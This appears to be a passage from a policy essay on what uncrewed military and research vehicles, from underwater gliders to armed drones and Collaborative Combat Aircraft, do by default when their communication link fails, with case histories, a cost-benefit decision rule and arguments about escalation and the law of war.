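In the manual's sample mission, the glider surfaces at every waypoint, at the end of the route, and whenever it has had no communication for 20 minutes. It then waits up to two minutes for a satellite position and five minutes for an operator to interrupt. If nobody does, it resumes the mission, whereas an aerial drone like the Skydio X10 returns home when it loses contact.

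An abort needs a more serious reason. The glider aborts if it goes too deep, stays at the same depth for two minutes (it may have hit the bottom or caught on something), runs low on battery power or finds that its next waypoint is too far away. It has three ways of reaching the surface:

1. If the software still seems reliable, it drops the mission plan, makes the glider buoyant and switches on all communication and locating devices.
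2. If the software may be at fault, only the basic programs that run the pumps and radios stay in use. The glider then remains at the surface until an operator intervenes.
3. If the computer stops resetting a separate watchdog circuit for 2 or 16 hours, depending on the setting, the circuit burns through a wire and releases a weight.

Each method depends on less working equipment than the one before. The sample mission triggers a software abort after 7,000 seconds without a reset, 200 seconds before the two-hour circuit would act. The order matters because a glider that has dropped its weight can't dive again until someone replaces the weight.

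A Rutgers University log (2023) shows the software making this choice. After an error in one of its behaviors, a glider compared its depth with a working limit of 360 meters and a crush depth of 400 meters. It was shallower than the working limit, so it kept its weight. The log also gives a minimum wait of ten minutes and a maximum of four hours before burning the wire, which suggests the software waits longer when the glider is in less danger. A later Rutgers log (2026) records an abort in March for running over time, so the manual's abort codes are still in use.

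A vehicle waiting at the surface for a ship has to save power. The Seaglider, an underwater glider, can sleep between calls at an interval the operator sets, according to its *Parameter Reference Manual*. If a glider misses a call, its pilots can look for it through Argos, a separate satellite service, according to *Glider Lab*, a guide from the US government fisheries laboratory SWFSC.

If Argos finds nothing, the search area grows quickly. A glider moving at 1 km/h in a one-knot current could be up to 17 km from its last known position after six hours and 68 km after a day, which expands the area from about 900 to nearly 15,000 square kilometers.

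### Choosing an abort action in hostile water

When a research crew loses contact with its vehicle, it wants the vehicle on the surface, where a ship can find it, but a navy may not want this because an enemy can find the vehicle there too.

| Abort action | When it makes sense | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Surface and call | Open water with no enemy nearby | Someone else sees the vehicle, jams its call or takes it |
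| Drop ballast | The pump or computer has failed | The vehicle can't dive again and drifts |
| Go to a meeting point | Surfacing on the spot is dangerous or impossible | Navigation errors; an enemy who knows the point |
| Sit on the bottom | Shallow water, until ships have passed | Mud or nets trap the vehicle, and it can't call by radio |
| Sink itself | Capture seems likely | Certain loss; divers may still recover it in shallow water |

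A peacetime operator would try these options roughly in this order. Near an enemy coast, going to the meeting point or settling on the seabed might come first. The last two options also leave the owner unsure whether the vehicle is lost, because a vehicle hiding on the bottom is as silent as one that has sunk by accident.

Ice changes the order too, because a buoyant vehicle under an ice shelf rises until it is pinned against the ice. The safest default is usually to retrace its route to open water, which requires working propulsion and navigation. British scientists lost Autosub-2 on an Antarctic mission in 2005, and the University of Gothenburg lost its vehicle Ran in January 2024 during work under Antarctica's floating glaciers, according to Marine Technology News' *AI is Boosting Operational Autonomy* (2025).

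### How often vehicles disappear

*Underwater Glider Reliability and Implications for Survey Design* (Brito, Smeed and Griffiths, 2014) draws on records of 205 missions by 12 European laboratories between 2008 and 2012. Technical problems ended 63 missions early. The laboratories lost ten gliders, which is about 5 percent of missions, or one loss per 575 days at sea. Five of the ten disappeared in polar waters, where there was little chance of sending a ship.

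Of the missions that ended early, 15 did so because of leaks, nine because of power or battery problems, and six because of the buoyancy pump. Communications failures were not among the three most common causes. A deep-diving glider had about a 50 percent chance of completing 90 days without ending its mission early, but a 97 percent chance of surviving a 30-day mission without being lost. The abort routines probably explain part of that difference, though the survey didn't test them separately.

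With some propeller-driven vehicles, many faults appear early, so operators can reduce the risk by watching the first tens of kilometers before sending the vehicle out of reach. Brito and colleagues concluded that this would help less with gliders, whose failure rate stayed almost constant after the first days. Their data are more than a decade old and come from research missions, and navies publish little comparable information about their losses.

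### The glider China took in 2016

On 15 December 2016, the American survey ship USNS Bowditch was recovering two gliders about 50 nautical miles northwest of Subic Bay in the Philippines. A Chinese naval rescue ship came within about 500 yards and sent out a small boat, which took one of the gliders. CBS News' *U.S. underwater drone seized by China, Pentagon says* reported that the Chinese crew acknowledged the Americans' radio messages but ignored their demands to return the glider, and radioed "We are returning to normal operations" as their ship left.

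According to the Pentagon (2016), the glider had just finished a preprogrammed survey route and was returning to the Bowditch. It was on the surface for its owner to collect, so its abort logic was irrelevant, and at 1 km/h it was too slow to evade a boat. Any vehicle that surfaces to communicate or await recovery is similarly exposed to capture, and Iran's seizure of Saildrones in 2022 showed that a working link offers little protection.

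According to Xinhua's *China to hand over underwater drone to US in appropriate manner* (2016), China's defense ministry said the crew had found an "unidentified device" and examined it to protect passing ships. This is hard to believe, because the owner was a few hundred yards away and asking for it back. Fravel (2016), in *The Implications of China's Seizure of a U.S. Navy Drone*, called the seizure a political act, not an attempt to enforce maritime law. Bonnie Glaser, a China specialist, told CBS News that it was probably a signal to the incoming Trump administration.

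The legal dispute over whether the glider had sovereign immunity was more serious, and the Saildrones later raised the same question. The United States called the glider a "sovereign immune vessel". Two American legal scholars, James Kraska and Raul Pedrozo, accepted that it wasn't a warship but considered it a government vessel with the same immunity as one. In *The US Underwater Drone is not Entitled to Sovereign Immunity*, Yan (2016) replied that a "vessel" must be usable for transportation, while the glider was a machine for reconnaissance. But a survey ship also exists to gather data, which weakens Yan's distinction. Even if the glider was only a device, that alone wouldn't entitle another navy to keep it.

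China handed the glider to the destroyer USS Mustin on 19 December, near where a Chinese crew had seized it. The loss would have been small, because the glider cost about $150,000, used mostly commercial technology and collected unclassified data. But The Navalist (2016) observed that Chinese state media and military commentators presented the seizure as worth repeating. Iran's capture of an American underwater vehicle in September 2026 shows that such seizures remain a risk.

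### Orca, Ghost Shark and their Chinese counterparts

The US Navy's Orca, built by Boeing, is about 26 meters long with its payload section. It runs on batteries recharged by a diesel generator, which needs air, so the vehicle has to come up regularly and can call its operators then. The Navy received a test vehicle in December 2023, with five more on order, and the program was still in testing in 2025. Its first intended job is laying mines. Public documents cover Orca's cost and delays in detail but don't appear to explain what it does after a missed call.

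Australia's Ghost Shark, made by the American company Anduril, is closer to regular service. The navy received the first one for testing and acceptance in early 2026, according to a Defense News report relayed in *Australia's Ghost Shark Reveals Its Underwater Warfare Potential* (Ghost Fleet Journal, 2026). By October, the Sydney factory was turning out more at an increasing rate for a fleet costing A$1.7 billion (about US$1.2 billion), according to *Australia advances undersea warfare capabilities* (Defence Ministers, 2026).

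That month Australia disclosed three payloads, which it had approved after secret trials. eNCA's *Australia's new Ghost Shark submarines grow some 'teeth'* (2026) lists them as up to 12 sea mines, equipment for special forces, and Altius aerial drones for reconnaissance and strikes. Newdick and Rogoway's *Ghost Shark Uncrewed Submarine Shown Launching Aerial Drones For The First Time* (2026) describes a video showing a 12-tube drone launcher and two masts that the vehicle can raise. If a mast carries an antenna, the vehicle could communicate without fully surfacing.

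Arthur (2026) wrote in *Australia unveils secretive Ghost Shark underwater drone payloads* that officials have been "furtive" about how they will use the Ghost Shark. In *Australia advances undersea warfare capabilities*, Luck (2026) also found little detail in the official announcement, which doesn't mention how the vehicle behaves when out of contact.

The three payloads need different defaults. If the vehicle misses its last call before delivering supplies, it can usually continue, because a late or unwanted crate does little harm. Aerial drones have to leave through the surface, where the vehicle can first ask for confirmation. Mines are the difficult case, because the vehicle can lay them without surfacing to ask.

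Suppose a vehicle sets out at 3 knots to mine a channel 1,000 km away. It will take about seven and a half days to get there, and if it travels the last 200 km without calling, its orders will be a day and a half old when it arrives. Its owner can program it to return with the mines unless it receives a final confirmation at the last call, but an enemy can then stop the mission by jamming that call. If the owner instead programs it to continue unless recalled, jamming won't stop the mission, but the vehicle will also lay its mines despite a ceasefire if its owner can't reach it.

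China showed two large underwater vehicles, labeled AJX002 and HSU100, at a parade in Beijing in September 2025. It doesn't appear to have published how either type behaves when out of contact. In May 2026, the US Navy's intelligence director told a government committee that China was developing undersea sensors, weapons and autonomous vehicles to counter American submarines, eNCA reported.

### Ukraine's underwater attack

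Ukraine has reported using a much smaller vehicle in combat. On 15 December 2025 its security service, the SBU, said that Sub Sea Baby underwater drones had hit a Russian Kilo-class submarine in the port of Novorossiysk. Russia denied any damage. Video of a large explosion beside the pier is good evidence of an attack, but not of its effect on the submarine.

The SBU hasn't explained how it controlled the drones. A moored submarine is a suitable target for a vehicle without a link, because the submarine's position is known in advance. If a drone took its last satellite fix 5 km away and then navigated with an error of 1 percent of the distance, it would arrive within 50 meters of its aim point on a submarine about 74 meters long. The drone would still have to get past the breakwaters, so an operator may have used an antenna at the surface to guide it part of the way.

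### When is a waiting vehicle a mine?

Sea mines have attacked without a link for more than a century, and some do more than explode on contact. The American Captor, which entered service in 1979, was a capsule anchored in deep water that listened for submarines and ignored surface ships. When it detected a submarine, it released a torpedo, which found the target with its own sonar. Like the Harpy, it selected individual targets of a type and in a place that people had chosen.

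The Department of Defense directive on autonomy excludes mines but covers guided munitions "capable of automated target selection". Captor's torpedo fits that description, but Captor as a whole was a mine. The directive doesn't define "mine", so whether it covers an armed vehicle that waits on the seabed is open to argument.

| What the vehicle does | Closest older weapon | Probable treatment under the directive |
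|---|---|---|
| Lays mines at points a person chose, then leaves | Minelaying submarine | The mines are excluded |
| Settles on the bottom and explodes when a ship passes | Mine that travels to its position | Probably a mine |
| Waits on the bottom and fires a torpedo at a matching submarine | Captor | Disputed: it resembles a mine but also meets the definition of an autonomous weapon |
| Waits, then moves to hunt or changes its area by itself | None | Autonomous weapon that needs senior review |

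Mobility is the best criterion for deciding which systems should go through the review. A minefield stays where it is, so its owner can warn ships away from it. The 1907 Hague Convention relies on this by requiring an owner that stops watching a field of contact mines to announce the danger zone as soon as military needs allow. Such a warning does not work for a vehicle that can move to another strait. A vehicle that can relocate and choose targets should therefore go through the review, even if it spends most of its time lying still.

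The opposing argument is that a vehicle can be safer than a mine, because it can return home when its mission ends and a friendly ship could send it a coded acoustic order to disarm. But the ship would have to come within a few kilometers, and the vehicle would need to reject false orders. An expiry date is more dependable because it needs no link. For example, the vehicle could disarm itself after 30 days unless it had surfaced and received an extension.

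### Poseidon

Russia's Poseidon is a nuclear-powered torpedo about 20 meters long that can carry a nuclear warhead across an ocean. In October 2025, President Vladimir Putin said Russia had launched one from a submarine and run its reactor for the first time. Russia has not made public how it controls the weapon, whether anyone can recall it after launch, or whether it needs a final order before it detonates.

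At 100 km/h, a 10,000 km voyage would take more than four days. Radio would not reach the weapon at depth, so recalling it would require an acoustic signal, a move to shallower water or a prearranged stop. Continuing by default could destroy a city after the war had ended, while aborting would leave a reactor and a nuclear warhead somewhere on the seabed.

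## Returning or completing the mission: how the cases compare

A wrong default on Poseidon could destroy a city, while on an underwater glider it might cost the owner about $150,000. Most uncrewed military vehicles fall between these extremes. The prices below are rough, and several are outside estimates.

| System | Rough price | Reusable | Armed | Who shares the space | Default after losing the link | Who can exploit it |
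|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MQ-9 Reaper | Over $20 million | Yes | Yes | Airliners in peacetime, friendly aircraft in war | Flies its lost-link profile back toward base | Jammers; anyone who learns the route |
| RQ-170 Sentinel | Secret | Yes | No | Other military aircraft | Returns to base | Iran, if its account is true |
| First-person-view drone with target lock | $450 and up | No | Yes | Soldiers and civilians near the front | Finishes the attack on the marked object | Anyone with smoke, nets or decoys |
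| Harpy | No reliable public figure | No | Yes | Anyone near a radar in the search area | Keeps searching for radars | Radar crews that switch off or use decoys |
| V2U without a modem | No reliable public figure | No | Yes | Civilians and traffic below | Flies on and probably picks a target | Anyone with a convincing decoy |
| Geran-2 without a data link | Tens of thousands of dollars | No | Yes | People in cities and neighboring countries | Flies to stored coordinates | Spoofers |
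| Magura V5 attack boat | Hundreds of thousands of dollars | No | Yes | Merchant ships and fishing boats | Not public | Jammers; the satellite provider; whoever finds it adrift |
| Saildrone Explorer | No reliable public figure | Yes | No | Ships of all kinds | Keeps sailing along its route | Any ship that can tow it |
| Underwater glider | About $150,000 | Yes | No | Ships, when it surfaces | Surfaces, calls, then resumes its mission | Any boat nearby when it surfaces |
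| Collaborative Combat Aircraft | Early target of $25–30 million | Yes | Yes | The crewed fighters it accompanies | Not public | Unknown |

After losing their link, the expensive aircraft return and most of the one-way weapons continue their missions. The Saildrone and the glider also continue, even though their owners want them back, because a slow, unarmed vehicle does little damage by doing so. The choice therefore depends on both what the vehicle cost and what it might hit.

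### A simple decision rule

Continuing beats returning when

**qV − wH > rA**

- q is the chance that the vehicle hits the chosen target after losing its link.
- V is the value of hitting that target.
- w is the chance that the vehicle strikes something unintended.
- H is the cost of that harm.
- r is the chance of recovering the vehicle if it returns.
- A is what the vehicle is worth to its owner, including any secrets on board.

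The left side is what the owner can expect to gain by continuing, and the right side is what they can expect to save by turning back. This simple version assumes that continuing uses up the vehicle and that returning harms nobody. The example below uses invented numbers for two very different aircraft sent against the same supply truck.

| | Cheap one-way drone | Expensive reusable aircraft |
|---|---|---|
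| q | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| V | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| w | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| H | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| r | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| A | $500 | $20 million |
| Expected gain from continuing (qV − wH) | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Expected saving from returning (rA) | $150 | $18 million |
| Better default | Continue | Return |

For the expensive aircraft, A determines the result. Continuing would make sense only if the target were worth more than $36 million. For the cheap drone, A hardly matters, since even a certain recovery would save only $500. The result depends instead on the harm, and the gain from continuing would disappear if w rose from 2 percent to 10 percent.

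A Reaper can finish an attack without destroying itself, by firing a missile and then flying home. If s is its chance of getting home after the attack, the right side of the rule becomes (r − s)A. With s at 0.85, the extra risk costs $1 million, which is still too much for one truck. But if attacking adds no risk to the aircraft, the right side is zero and the aircraft's price no longer matters. The owner of a $20 million aircraft then has to decide only whether the target is worth the possible harm, just as the owner of a $500 drone does.

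Returning also lets the owner try again. A power station will still be there tomorrow, so V should count only the advantage of hitting it today. A missile launcher that is about to fire may be gone in ten minutes, so V is close to the full value of hitting it.

H, the term for unintended harm, is the hardest to estimate. It covers both breaking a fence and hitting a bus full of passengers, and an average of half a million dollars describes neither. The weapon's owner usually doesn't bear the harm, and so has an incentive to set H too low. The law of war also forbids deliberate attacks on civilians, whatever the military gain. It forbids attacks on lawful targets if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage, but doesn't specify how much harm a given advantage can justify.

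A designer can avoid assigning a value to H by limiting w, for example by letting the software continue only if the chance of a wrong strike is below 2 percent. To be 95 percent confident that the chance is that low, testers would need about 150 realistic attacks without a wrong strike. The best-known Ukrainian trial of terminal guidance covered ten launches.

### How the default changes the enemy's behavior

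A drone's default response to a lost link affects how often links fail, which the rule so far does not account for. If jamming reliably sends a drone home, a jammer is a cheap defense, and the enemy will buy more of them.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a drone succeeds in 70 percent of missions with a working link and in 50 percent if it continues without one. A drone that returns after losing its link never succeeds. The enemy jams 60 percent of missions if it learns that jamming makes drones return, but only 20 percent if they continue.

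| | Missions that succeed if the default is to return | Missions that succeed if the default is to continue |
|---|---|---|
| Links fail only by accident, in 5% of missions | 66.5% | 69% |
| The enemy adapts its jamming to the default | 28% | 66% |

The drawbacks of the cautious default appear only when someone has a reason to cut the link, so a planner who used peacetime failure rates would think it had almost none. *The vulnerability of autonomous warfare systems* (Otenli, 2026) makes the same point about military operations in general, which depend on links and position signals that an adversary has "every incentive to deny".

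A war game gives some support for this. *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues, 2020) adapted a commercial tabletop game to set an American company against a Russian one, with rules for jamming. Compared with both crewed and fully autonomous vehicles, the remotely operated combat vehicles had disadvantages that opponents could easily exploit. But the team played only two games, with rules based on assumptions about how well the autonomous vehicles would work. The players also often used the robots as bait, which makes sense only if A is low. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Armored combat vehicles experts seek to determine if expensive unmanned tanks* (2021) raised the opposite possibility, that an army might find its robots too valuable to lose.

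An enemy could also exploit an aircraft that continues its mission after losing its link. Jamming prevents the operator from cancelling the attack, so an enemy who wants an embarrassing strike could move civilians to the target and then turn on the jammer.

### The argument between caution and completion

Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, set out the main case for completing the mission in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. In his view, only a person may start a sequence of actions that could kill, but the weapon may then finish it without further oversight, as long as it stays within authorized limits, including those of space and time.

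Work's example is the CBU-105, an air-dropped dispenser that flies to a group of vehicles and releases 40 small warheads, each of which selects its own vehicle to attack. Keeping a human in charge of every warhead would take 40 operators, and each would have only seconds to decide. Work adds that a strict supervision rule could push commanders toward unguided weapons that do more harm to bystanders.

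The example is convincing because so little changes in a few seconds. It is weaker support for letting a drone fly on for hours, and Work's own history of American weapons shows why. The Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile of the 1980s flew to a ship's expected position, then searched the area the ship could have reached since launch. A ship moving at 30 knots could be anywhere within about 700 square nautical miles after half an hour, and within about 2,800 after an hour. Doubling the delay quadruples both the area and the number of other ships the missile might find there.

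Work also describes the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS), which engineers developed after the 1991 Gulf War to hunt mobile missile launchers. It could fly 70 miles (about 113 km) and search 62 square miles (161 square km). It passed its tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it because leaders thought the risk of unintended attacks was too high, especially over larger areas or longer missions. A data link would have let an operator check the target, but it would have raised the price, and the enemy could have attacked it.

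The law of war is another reason for caution. Under a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, attackers must cancel an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts similar duties. An operator who has lost the link can't notice such a change or act on it. Defenders of completion reply that an artillery crew can't recall a shell either, and that people are judged under the law by what they knew when they decided. That is a good answer for short flights, but on long ones the commander knows at launch that the information will become outdated, so the law gives a strong reason to limit how long the weapon may continue.

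Friendly troops are at risk for the same reason. The link carries updates as well as orders, so a drone that loses it doesn't receive word that its own infantry has just taken the trench. Schwencke (2026) argues in *For the U.S., the autonomous battlefield must have a tether* that the American preference for keeping a human "on the loop", able to step in, is not only normative. The risk to friendly troops gives commanders a practical reason for it, whatever their view of the ethics.

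Supporters of completion point out that operators make mistakes too. Work cites an analysis of Afghanistan in which misidentified targets accounted for about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused, and people made most of those errors. So w isn't zero when the link works, and the comparison should be based on how much it rises when the link fails. But a target lock doesn't correct the error of an operator who marked the wrong truck, and it removes the chance to notice it.

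The simplest argument for completing the mission is that it will otherwise fail. Andrew Metrick of CNAS said the military should assume that its communications will "break and fail" in places during a major war (Losey, 2023, *Military must train to fight when communications break down*). Many missions would fail without a link, but that doesn't determine what a particular vehicle should do. A surveillance drone, for example, can often return and fly again the next day.

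CSIS adds that rivals won't wait, and that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture" while Russia learns from every attack. From this it concludes only that the US military should start experimenting in its own exercises, where a mistaken strike would hit a plywood target. A rival's progress makes failed missions more damaging, but it doesn't improve an American drone's ability to tell a tank from a tractor.

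### Options in between

A designer doesn't have to pick one default for the whole flight. The right choice changes with what the operator has already decided.

| Phase when the link fails | Sensible default | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| On the way to the area | Return | Nobody has chosen a target |
| Searching | Wait briefly, then return | The link may come back, but nobody has chosen a target |
| Target chosen, minutes away | Continue until a time limit, then break off | The choice is recent but will go stale |
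| Last seconds of an attack | Finish | Little can change, and a sudden turn could hit something nearby |
| After firing | Return | The vehicle has no task left |

For a one-way drone, "return" means crashing in an empty area or disarming. Under this scheme, a small jammer beside the target no longer protects it, so the enemy has to jam much farther out, with more power. The software must also correctly determine which phase the mission is in. In Kuwait, a Reaper tried to take off again while turning off a runway because its programmed response didn't fit the situation.

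The decision rule can help set the time limit. For the cheap drone in the earlier example, if w starts at 2 percent and rises by one percentage point for every minute without contact, as people and vehicles move around, the expected harm cancels the expected gain after about eight minutes. The drone should break off sooner, because the chance of hitting the right target is falling too. A limit on area works similarly, since a larger area contains more things to hit by mistake.

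Prior authorization goes further by letting a commander approve a kind of target in advance, which the vehicle may then attack even if the link fails. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, imagines a later generation of uncrewed fighters that a commander has cleared to attack any enemy bombers they identify during a mission. The commander would remain responsible. He thinks this is more plausible for targeting ships and aircraft than people on the ground, and the reasoning resembles the case for the Harpy. Few things look like a bomber to a good sensor, and a war zone over the ocean contains few bystanders. Under the 2023 directive, such an aircraft would probably need a senior review, because "enemy bombers" is a class of targets.

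Relays, narrow beams and backup satellites make lost links rarer, but some links will still fail, so the vehicle needs a default for whether to return or complete the mission. When links almost never fail, crews also get little practice in handling a failure.

### Collaborative Combat Aircraft

The US Air Force will soon have to make these choices for its Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), jet-powered drones that fly with crewed fighters. The two types are General Atomics' YFQ-42A Vengeance and Anduril's YFQ-44A Fury. The Fury fired a missile in July 2026 and the Vengeance in November, both at digital targets over the Mojave Desert, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics* (2026). Both companies received production contracts in June, when the Air Force planned to buy more than 150 aircraft by the end of the decade. By September, according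 to Trevithick's *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032* (2026), the goal was at least 500 by 2032, plus 500 drones to succeed the Reaper.

Officially, a CCA "will not autonomously employ weapons". The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* adds that only a human operator can decide to release a weapon, and that the operator keeps command and control of the aircraft "at all times". No radio link can guarantee uninterrupted control. In the same statement, a general explains that the aircraft can carry out the firing sequence by itself within parameters a pilot has defined.

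These statements rule out choosing a new target after a lost link, but they do not cover a link that fails after a pilot approves a shot and before the missile leaves the aircraft. The CCA could fire, because a human has decided, or hold fire, because the human can no longer change the decision. The Air Force has not publicly said which the aircraft would do. The question is mostly settled once the missile is in the air, because the AIM-120 used in both tests has its own radar for the last part of its flight.

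Under the decision rule, an aircraft this expensive should usually go home if it loses its link before firing. But a CCA flies as part of a team, and if it leaves, the team loses the missiles it carries. The Mitchell Institute's *Five Imperatives for Developing Collaborative Combat Aircraft* (2022) argues that CCAs' effectiveness will depend mainly on how well they team with humans. A useful first step might be to fly to an agreed meeting point and try to regain the link at short range. The CCA would go home only if that failed. The fighter pilot would have to know the plan, since an uncontrolled jet approaching from behind is a collision risk.

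Trained software makes lost-link behavior harder to design. In *A Rulebook for Surprises* (2026), Major Greg Search, the first Air Force pilot to operate a CCA, contrasts older drones, which follow fixed, approved actions when they lose contact, with trained software that works out its own solutions. On its first live flight on a CCA, the software had to stay inside an area at a set height and speed. It made an inappropriate turn, and Search ordered it onto a planned heading to reduce the risk of a collision.

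Search says crews should judge such surprises on their merits, because the Air Force is paying for improvisation. That is reasonable while someone is watching, but after a lost link nobody can judge or correct a surprise. This is a strong argument for switching the aircraft to simple, fixed rules when the link is lost, although those rules may get it shot down. One compromise would be to let the trained software choose the route home while a separate program enforces the boundaries and keeps the weapons locked.

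Search also notes that a pilot racing to intercept an enemy may be able to send an order only once every five minutes. The drone may not be able to tell a busy pilot from a dead link. The link therefore needs an automatic heartbeat signal, but that signal must not hide a pilot's loss of control, as it did with the British drone that kept circling near Lydd in 2025. In October an F-22 pilot directed a Fury in flight through high-level orders (Stassis, 2026, *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*). Such orders let the pilot transmit less often but require the aircraft to do more on each order.

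An overloaded pilot might not notice that one of several drones has gone silent, and a better radio won't solve that problem. *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior acquisition officer, said in December that the mental load was "literally overwhelming" operators.

*U.S. Air Force Awards CCA Production Contracts* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that the Air Force also buys the aircraft and their mission software separately. This lets it change suppliers, but someone has to make sure that every combination responds to a lost link in the same way. The Navy's boat accidents off California showed what can go wrong between two suppliers' programs. Air Combat Command has drafted three volumes of CCA operating manuals, which may cover lost links. Both types are due to take part in the Emerald Flag exercise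 in December 2026, but the Air Force says it will release only limited details afterward.

### When many links fail at once

A default that is acceptable when one drone loses its link may be dangerous when several hundred lose theirs at once. If a crisis began with mass jamming or an attack on satellites, many vehicles would start their default behavior within minutes, while leaders were still trying to find out what was happening.

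If 200 armed drones lost their links and each had a 1 percent chance of striking something unintended, the expected number of wrong strikes would be two, and the chance of at least one would be 87 percent. The 87 percent figure assumes that the errors are independent. Drones with the same software may all make the same mistake, so most days could pass without a wrong strike and dozens could then happen in a single day.

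Returning can also make a crisis worse. If every surveillance drone flew home, each side would lose its view of the other's forces and might assume the worst. The jamming side might read the withdrawal as a retreat, or as a sign that its opponent was clearing the area for a strike. A solar storm or a software fault at a satellite company could set off the same chain of events without an attack.

In a war game described in RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), the speed of autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. Players also set their machines to different levels of autonomy to signal resolve. Mass jamming would break that kind of signaling, because a government that wanted to de-escalate could no longer change the settings. RAND's summary doesn't mention lost links, so applying the game's results to them is an inference.

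Lin-Greenberg (2022) argues in *Wargame of Drones* that drones can limit escalation in ways that crewed aircraft can't. Shooting one down kills no crew, so it should cause less anger and less pressure to retaliate. This suggests that many drones crashing or flying home after losing their links might not start a war. The argument is less reassuring about drones that continue their attacks, since the lack of a pilot would not lessen the anger of the people they hit.

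Other studies are less directly relevant. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) gave AI players control of two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute and concluded that the source of escalation in such games is still unknown. Their game concerns software that advises or replaces leaders, not vehicles that have lost contact. *Aquatic Tiger* (Garlauskas 2026) describes a war game in which long-range underwater drones were useful around Taiwan, including for swarm attacks at chokepoints, but vulnerable in the shallow strait. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* argues that popular claims about "flash wars", in which machines escalate faster than people can react, have had little testing.

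Policymakers may keep the most autonomous weapons out of a crisis. Harvard's Belfer Center considers the United States unlikely to use fully autonomous weapons against a Chinese blockade of Taiwan because of the risk of escalation. But a drone that needs human input while its link works could still be on patrol there, and its default behavior would determine what it did if jamming cut the link.

Governments could agree on some defaults in advance. CNAS (2024) proposed extending existing US–Chinese agreements to uncrewed craft and developing standard signals for them. One could mean "no operator in control", like transponder code 7400. Such a signal would help an enemy in wartime, but in a tense peace it could keep a captain from mistaking a drifting boat for an attack. Breaking Defense reported that an earlier CNAS war game with the Hoover Institution found that the United States and its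 allies should adopt safety rules for uncrewed systems even if China refused or cheated. For example, an unarmed patrol boat that keeps its distance after losing its link is safer for both sides, whatever the other side's boats do.

No public war game appears to have run the same mass-jamming crisis twice with different defaults. Such a game would have to include vehicles from all the services, because an Air Force drone flying home and a Navy boat holding position could get in each other's way or leave the same area unwatched. Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the Pentagon plans to bring its scattered drone programs together under an Autonomous Warfare Command, which should reach initial capability by 1 October 2027. The new command would be well placed to run such a game.
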